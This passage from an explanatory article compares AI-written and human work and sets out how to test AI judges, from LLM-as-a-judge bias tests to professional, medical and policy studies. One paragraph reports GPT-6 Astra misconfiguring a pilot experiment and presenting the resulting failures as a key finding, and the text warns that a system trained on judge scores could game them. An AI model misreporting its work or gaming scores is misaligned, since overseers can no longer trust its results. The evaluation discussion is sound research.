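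Citations can also bias an AI judge that doesn't open them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites research on authority bias, in which a model may favor an answer with citations even if they are invented. Du and colleagues removed citations before scoring quality, because long or complicated ones could disturb their judge's scoring, and checked them separately. In that check, a model lists each statement with its cited web page, then decides whether the page supports the statement. In the 2025 results, 90% of the citations by Perplexity's agent passed, compared with 78% for OpenAI's.

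### Do AI judges prefer AI writing?

Nemkova, Polat and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Situation Awareness*, had GPT-4o and LLaMA 3 write 60 reports on conflict and unrest in 13 countries, for use in peacebuilding. Three AI models answered seven yes-or-no questions about each report, such as whether it seemed complete. These are the average shares of possible points:

| Judge | GPT-4o's reports | LLaMA 3's reports |
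|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA 3 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Claude 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Two senior staff members of the United Nations Development Programme answered the same questions and gave both models' reports between 0.60 and 0.64.

GPT-4o gave its own reports a perfect score, but most of the gap between its scores and the experts' looks like general leniency rather than favoritism. Claude 2 had written none of the reports and was almost as generous, while LLaMA 3 rated its own reports below GPT-4o's. GPT-4o favored its own reports by 0.07, and LLaMA 3 favored those same reports by 0.04, so preference for its own work may explain only about 0.03 of GPT-4o's score. Leniency does less harm in a comparison, because it raises both reports' scores, but it would invalidate a test of whether reports are acceptable.

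These models are old, and the study had no human-written reports, so it can't show whether AI judges prefer AI writing to human writing. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. Using a judge from another company avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but that judge may still prefer AI prose in general.

In the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, a large project at the University of Zurich, an AI judge strongly favors human-written papers over AI-written ones. AI agents write complete economics papers from public data, and these papers compete in a tournament that includes human-written papers from top journals. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite picks the winner of each match (Zampa, 2026, *Following the Crowd*). Its instructions are to reward novel questions, credible methods and openness about limitations, and to penalize weak evidence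 of cause and effect.

On April 13, 2026, the 41 human papers had an average Elo rating of 1743, and the 981 AI papers averaged 1263. Elo ratings are based on wins and losses, as in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a 480-point gap means that the human paper should win about 94% of matches. The tournament was running about 50 matches a day, so the ratings have probably changed since.

AI judges therefore don't always prefer AI writing. But even if the verdict is right, the judge may have reached it because its training data included the published papers or praise for them. Zampa also found that AI papers on heavily researched topics had higher ratings. The agents may do better work on familiar topics, or the judge may be more easily convinced by papers on them. Human papers showed no such pattern, which suggests the first explanation, but 41 papers are too few to settle it. In describing the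 tournament, Zampa doesn't mention having people check the verdicts. This would be fairly easy because the project publishes all its papers. Economists could judge a random sample of the same matches without seeing the results.

### When the judge doesn't know the answer

Krumdick and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that AI judges were much less reliable on questions they could not answer themselves, and that giving them a correct answer written by a person helped considerably. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) describes the basic setup, in which the judge receives the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, then returns "true" or "false" with an explanation.

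The reference answer makes the judge's task easier. Suppose the battery report gives the subsidy's cost as $250,000 per permanent job. To check this figure without a reference, the judge has to separate permanent workers from temporary builders and allocate the costs correctly. With an expert's calculation in the prompt, it mainly has to compare two figures and check whether they are based on the same assumptions. If the expert's figure is wrong, the judge will mark correct reports as false.

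An AI model can replace human raters only for the parts of a report that have a correct answer. When it rates an analyst's recommendation, it can show anchoring bias, just as a human rater can.

In DeepResearch Bench, the AI judge's agreement with the experts fell from 71.3% to 66.6% when Du and colleagues removed the reference report. An AI agent had written that report, so it can't have given the judge an expert's knowledge. It probably helped by giving the judge a fixed standard, which made the judge less likely to give every report high marks.

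### A test for replacing a rater

Human raters disagree with each other, so a fair test of an AI judge is whether it does about as well as one more human rater would. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this idea into a statistical procedure that needs at least three raters and between 50 and 100 items.

Suppose three raters score a report's reasoning 2, 3 and 3, and the AI judge gives it a 3. The procedure leaves out the first rater and compares that rater's score and the judge's score with the other two. The judge matches them exactly and the omitted rater is a point away, so the judge wins on this report. Researchers repeat this for every report and test whether the judge does well enough against that rater, with an allowance in the judge's favor because it costs less. They then do the same for each of the other raters. If the judge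 passes against at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests, it may replace a human rater.

The procedure requires the same people to rate every item, which is impractical with long reports. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror et al., 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly samples items, takes three human ratings of each, and replaces one with the AI judge's rating. The judge passes if raters in the mixed panels agree with each other nearly as well as raters in the all-human panels do. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. If human agreement is 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.60, so agreement in the mixed panels may fall no lower than 0.34. The result also has to be statistically convincing, which often takes about 100 items.

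Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 collections of human ratings. With one standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and collection, or 35%. With the prompt that suited each model best, they passed in 95. Researchers who try several prompts and report only the one that passes will therefore make their judge look better than it is. Passing on one task is also weak evidence that a model will pass on another. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 collections with at least one prompt, but no model passed with the standard prompt on one collection, which was about persuasion.

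Omar and colleagues advise against the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass if the raters hardly agree. The test also can't detect mistakes that the judge and the raters share.

An AI judge could rank reports much as people do and still score every AI report slightly higher than people would. Suppose the human raters score the analysts' reports 0.2 points higher on average than the AI reports, while an AI judge scores the AI reports 0.3 points higher. Replacing one of three raters with this judge would shrink the analysts' lead to about 0.03 points, and replacing all three would put the AI reports 0.3 points ahead. The judge might still pass a test of general agreement, so researchers also need to compare its average gap between AI and human reports with the raters' gap.

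### The AI judge in the running example

The study of 40 policy questions does not use AI judges for its main result. It is designed to detect differences of less than half a point, and no published test shows that an AI judge's bias between AI reports and analysts' reports is that small.

Two AI judges from companies that did not build the writing system score the reports in a separate experiment, after the human raters have finished. Each judge gets the raters' rubric, the source packet and all 48 pairs, including the eight pairs of human reports. It compares every pair three times in each order, for a total of 288 comparisons per judge. At 13 cents each, these would cost about $37, although the source packets will raise the price. The researchers fix the prompts and model versions in the plan and save every response.

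| Check | What the researchers compare | Result that rules a judge out |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The analysts' average lead according to the judge and according to the raters | The two leads differ by more than 0.1 points |
| Replacement | Agreement in panels with and without the judge, by Omar and colleagues' method | The judge fails |
| Planted flaws | How many of the 64 flaws in the eight altered pairs the judge and the raters find | The judge finds clearly fewer |
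| Padding | Scores for eight AI reports before and after adding 700 words of true but useless text | The average score rises |

The replacement check can use 88 reports with at least three ratings each, slightly fewer than Omar and colleagues recommend, so a good judge might fail it by chance. The fairness check has only 40 questions, so its estimated leads are also uncertain, and a judge could miss the 0.1-point limit by chance. Both risks are acceptable because wrongly trusting a judge would do more damage than continuing to pay raters.

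An AI model can be more useful for checking citations, because it can check every cited statement, while the assistants check only a sample. Comparing the model's results with the assistants' on that sample shows how often the model is wrong. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such error rates into its estimates, and the running example uses a simple version of this method.

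Suppose the model marks 12% of the statements in the AI reports as unsupported. On the statements that the assistants also checked, it caught 80% of the unsupported ones and wrongly marked 5% of the supported ones. The corrected estimate of the share of unsupported statements is (12 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 9.3%. The researchers calculate the error rates separately for the analysts' reports because the model may detect mistakes more reliably in one kind of writing than in the other.

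If a judge passes all four checks, the team may use it to screen later versions of the same AI system on similar questions. People would still rate a random sample of the later versions' reports, since a new version may write in a way that misleads the judge. Nobody may use the judge's scores to train the system, because it could learn to get higher scores without improving its analysis.

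## What have the comparisons found, and why do they disagree?

In 2025, professionals from 44 occupations rated almost half of one AI model's work as at least equal to a human expert's. In November 2026, much newer models attempted tasks from a research organization, and none met the organization's standard for employees on any task. Both results can be right because the studies used different tasks, standards and raters. Medical studies disagree more directly. AI reports were clearly worse than clinicians' reports in some and about equal in others.

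### Professional work

The study of 44 occupations is OpenAI's *GDPval*. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, each with a request, any files needed and the finished product. The published results cover 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. The average task takes an expert about seven hours, so most are much smaller jobs than the policy reports in the running example.

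Each AI model attempted every task three times. Three other experts from the occupation compared each attempt with the human's work, both unlabeled. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated better than or equal to the human's. Because this figure includes ties, it would be above 50% if the AI and human work were equally good. For example, if experts had called 10% of pairs equal and split the rest evenly, the figure would have been 55%.

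Some experts may have recognized the AI work. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the writing. OpenAI's own models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

Most models lost mainly because they hadn't fully followed the instructions. GPT-5 followed them better and lost mainly through formatting faults, such as black squares in more than half of its PDF files. Prompting it to check how its files looked removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Layout therefore accounted for part of its deficit, and a study of policy reports can largely remove this effect by using a common template.

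Work that lost a comparison was often still usable. OpenAI asked additional experts to grade GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. They considered about 29% unfit for use, including about 3% that was harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23% of cases, they disagreed with the first expert and preferred GPT-5's version. The rest, nearly half, was acceptable but weaker than the human's.

The Remote Labor Index also asks whether AI work is at least as good as a professional's, but AI does far worse on it. It contains 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. They include architecture, video, graphic design and data analysis. When the index launched in late 2025, the best AI agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects, or six of them. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, or about 38, according to the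 Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1%.)

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' work. In the first round, in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including short research reports and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee. It had one attempt and no human help. Epoch graded the results by hand against a rubric of what it expects from its staff. A score of 100% would mean that AI could take over the task.

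Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. The models may have satisfied the easier items, so these scores don't mean they were two-thirds of the way to replacing an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A rater who saw only the write-up might have found this result interesting. The error was visible only in the experiment's settings, so raters of empirical reports need the data and code as well as the sources.

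In the November round of *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six models fully met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

The zero is a little less damning than it looks. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If Epoch removes tasks once AI can do them, the remaining ones will always look hard. People may also fall short of a rubric that describes ideal work. Blind grading of employees' work with the same rubric would show how far 82% is below the employees' own scores.

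### Medicine

AI scribes write clinical notes from the audio of a consultation. The US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 of them with 18 clinicians (physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers). According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the tools and the clinicians worked from the same recordings of five standardized primary care visits. Thirty blinded raters scored the notes on a modified, ten-item PDQI-9.

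EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes, New Study Finds* reports that the human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. The gap was largest for a visit about back pain, recorded with background noise, where the human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3. The scores were 42.2 and 34.8 for a visit about chest pain in which both people wore masks, and 38.4 and 32.8 for one about heart failure. In the other two cases, where one or both speakers had an accent, the differences were not significant.

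Averaged over the ten items, the three significant gaps are about 2.4, 0.7 and 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 5, all larger than the half-point margin in the running example. But five visits are a small sample of primary care, no matter how many people rate the notes. The result is also an average across 11 tools. A clinic would normally buy only one, and the best tool may have done considerably better than the average.

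A South Korean study of chest X-rays found a much smaller gap. Seven chest radiologists independently judged reports by radiologists and by an AI model trained on 8.8 million earlier reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. They accepted 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports when minor corrections were allowed, and 66.8% and 75.7% when a report had to be acceptable as written.

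On the looser standard, the researchers found no evidence of a difference (p = 0.36), which alone doesn't show non-inferiority. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 percentage points in the AI's favor to 2.5 in the radiologists' favor, so the AI would have met a non-inferiority margin of three percentage points if the researchers had set one beforehand. On the stricter standard, the AI trailed the radiologists by 8.9 points.

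The two kinds of report also contained different mistakes. The AI reports identified 81.2% of the X-rays with an abnormality that called for referral, compared with 59.4% for the radiologists' reports. But the AI reports correctly cleared only 81% of the other X-rays, compared with 93.6% for the radiologists' reports. If 200 of 1,000 patients had such an abnormality, the AI reports would catch about 44 more cases and raise about 100 more false alarms. A hospital's preference would depend on how serious each kind of mistake is, which similar acceptance rates don't measure. Most of the radiologists thought the AI reports were not yet reliable enough to replace their own.

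The chest X-ray reports that did much better on one dataset than on another came from Flamingo-CXR, an older Google system. Raters in that study compared each AI report with a clinician's, while the South Korean radiologists judged whether a report was good enough, so comparing the two studies' results doesn't show how much the technology has improved.

The AI ECHO INSIGHT trial of heart ultrasound reports, presented at an American Heart Association meeting in November 2026, is more favorable to AI. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports that the AI reports were non-inferior to human ones and that the cardiologists who checked the drafts could not tell the two kinds apart. Because a cardiologist checked each draft, the trial is stronger evidence for using AI to prepare reports under supervision than for sending them out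 unchecked.

### Policy research and peer review

The study closest to the running example's subject is a pilot in the UK Foreign Office's Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy programme (K4DD), which gives officials quick reviews of evidence. Ten researchers used three AI tools on 19 products between October 2024 and April 2025 (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*). Fifteen were evidence reviews, each with six days of research.

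For each product, the researcher commented on the tool's quality, validity, relevance, verifiability and speed. The team classified 34% of the comments as positive, 20% as negative and 46% as mixed. Only 6% of comments on speed were negative, but comments on quality were slightly more often negative (28%) than positive (22%). The researchers found the tools most useful for getting to know a topic and clarifying the question, and less useful for assessing sources or writing the review.

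These are people's opinions of tools they had used themselves. The pilot did not have blinded raters compare AI reports with human ones, so it can't show which would have been better. None of the ten researchers described themselves as "careful optimists" about AI at the start, but three did by the end, so their later comments may reflect more practice with the tools or more goodwill toward them. The Behavioural Insights Team's exercise did compare two reviews, but a person had edited the AI-assisted one.

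Peer review has produced some of the best results for AI, in the studies by King and Worthington and by Kim and colleagues.

The table sets the main comparisons side by side.

| Study | AI | Human work | Raters | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Seven models from 2024–2025 | Work by experienced professionals | Experts in the same occupation, blinded | At least as good as the human's | 47.6% for the best model |
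| Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5, the best so far | Work by paid freelancers | Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety | At least as good as the human's | 15.8% |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Six recent models | A rubric based on employees' work | Epoch AI, by hand | Every item met | No task passed, and the two leading models averaged 82% and 65% |
| Veterans' clinical notes | 11 AI scribes | Notes by 18 clinicians | 30 people, blinded | Score out of 50 | Humans ahead in five cases, significantly in three |
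| South Korean X-rays | One specialized model | Radiologists' reports | Seven chest radiologists | Acceptable, with or without minor corrections | Equal with corrections, AI behind without them |
| Flamingo-CXR | One specialized model | Clinicians' reports | A panel of radiologists | At least as good, according to half the panel | 77.7% and 56.1% |
| AI ECHO INSIGHT | AI drafts | Human drafts | Cardiologists who checked the drafts | Non-inferiority | Non-inferior |
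| K4DD | Three tools from 2024–2025 | None | The ten researchers who used them | Personal opinion | 34% positive, 20% negative |
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | Reviews by well-paid academics | GPT-5.5, and three editors on ten pairs | The better review | AI won all 132 decided pairs |

### Which explanations have researchers tested?

Several explanations for the disagreement have direct support, because a study changed one feature and kept the rest much the same.

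| What changed | What stayed the same | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The model's date | The tasks in *GDPval* | GPT-4o had a win rate of 12.5% and GPT-5 one of 39.0% |
| The human reference | The AI reviews that Kim and colleagues tested | All three models beat the lowest-rated human reviewer, but only one beat the top-rated one |
| The threshold | The South Korean X-ray reports and their raters | The AI's deficit grew from 0.8 to 8.9 percentage points |
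| A relative or an absolute standard | The work on which GPT-5 lost | Nearly half was acceptable despite losing |
| The raters | The Chinese-to-English translations that Freitag and colleagues tested | Professionals ranked the two human translations first and second, and crowd workers ranked them second and seventh |
| The detail in the instructions | The subject of each task in *GDPval* | GPT-5 did worse when the prompts were 42% as long |

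Each of these factors can therefore change a result. But studies differ in several ways at once, so attributing the gap between two of them to a single factor is usually conjecture.

**Model date.** Avis and colleagues report that in 2023 two researchers, Haman and Školník, asked ChatGPT to do a literature review and found that two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist. Haman and Školník firmly advised against using it for research. Two years later, they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which found real and influential papers, and they strongly recommended it. The K4DD pilot used tools from between those two tests or shortly after, so its lukewarm verdict is weak evidence about current systems. The same is true of the Behavioural Insights Team's exercise, which used models from early 2024.

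Epoch's results are much worse for AI than OpenAI's even though Epoch tested newer models, so model age can't explain the difference. A similar gap appeared in early 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that GPT-5.2 had by then reached parity with the human experts on OpenAI's tasks. Around the same time, Epoch's Anson Ho tried to have leading AI agents do parts of his job, and they failed every task.

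**Instructions.** A more likely reason is that OpenAI defined more of the task in advance than Epoch did. OpenAI described each task fully, including where to find data and how to format the result. Epoch provided background and examples but left more to the model's judgment. In October, the models Epoch tested did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. For instance, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even after being shown many examples of Epoch's graphics, while an Epoch designer made a clean and simple one. The experiment with shorter prompts supports this explanation, although it used only GPT-5.

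The kind of work probably also matters. The Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's study both count how often AI matches a professional, and they appeared within weeks of each other, but the top scores they first reported were 2.5% and 47.6%, respectively. The index includes a lot of video, 3D design and architecture, which may have been especially hard for AI. Its evaluators may also have been stricter. The same people would have to judge work from both studies to separate these explanations.

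Whether a model succeeds depends on the threshold, and Epoch's employee standard is demanding. Hong found that two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when they analyzed a data center. A company that uses contractors for this work might call that a success, but one that needs an employee would not.

The threshold also affects how much time the AI's work saves. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task in *GDPval* from scratch. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, but an expert then needed an average of 109 minutes to review its work. If the expert redid the 61% of tasks that GPT-5 did not win, the average time per task would fall only to about 360 minutes. Redoing only the work that was unfit for use, at most about 18% of all tasks, would bring the average down to around 185 minutes. This estimate assumes that reviewers can recognize unfit work and that GPT-5's winning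 work was usable.

**Effort behind the human work.** The clinicians in the Veterans study knew that they were writing for a study and may have taken more care than they would between appointments. If so, the AI scribes could compare better with the clinicians' everyday notes. Rating a sample of those notes in the same way would test this. However, even strong human-written references don't always do better than AI-generated reports, as King and Worthington's study showed.

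It seems at least as plausible that poor speech recognition caused much of the gap in this study. The AI scribes had to work from a recording, and the gap was by far the largest in the case with background noise. The Dutch study of discharge summaries also had clinicians rate medical documents blind, but its AI system worked from patients' written records, and the AI and human summaries received equal total scores. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the scribes an accurate transcript and checking whether the gap disappears.

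Raters who need the work themselves may be harder to please. Epoch's graders knew exactly what Epoch would publish, while OpenAI's experts judged documents that somebody else had requested. Hwang and colleagues' experts were less inclined to defer to an AI judge on topics they knew very well. This explanation is still a guess, because no study has had both kinds of rater grade the Epoch tasks.

Financial or personal interests could also have affected the results. Epoch's graders were assessing whether AI could replace people in their own organization, and OpenAI was testing its own products. Epoch has handed one task partly to AI, and OpenAI ranked a competitor's model first, so neither result looks like simple favoritism. Raters with no stake in the result would still be more convincing.

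### Two thresholds and a later test in the running example

The study of 40 policy questions can examine some of these explanations. Comparing the raters' scores, preferences and "accept or revise" answers will show how much the verdict depends on the standard used, and comparing the averages for experts and officials will show how much it depends on the rater.

An assistant who doesn't know who wrote the reports sorts the changes that raters ask for into minor and major ones. The study can then publish two acceptance rates, as the South Korean researchers did. Suppose raters would accept 60% of the analysts' reports and 45% of the AI reports unchanged, and 88% and 86% after minor changes. An official who has someone to make minor corrections could use either kind, but one who receives the reports directly would do better with the analysts'.

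Because models change quickly, the study gives the AI system's exact version and test date wherever it states the main result. It publishes 32 of the 40 pairs and holds back the eight questions that have two human reports. A newer system can then write reports on those eight questions using the same source packets and cut-off date, without having had access to the analysts' work. New raters would judge its reports alongside the older system's, since they might be stricter than the first panel. This retest has to happen within a few months, before new models' training data includes events after the cut-off date.
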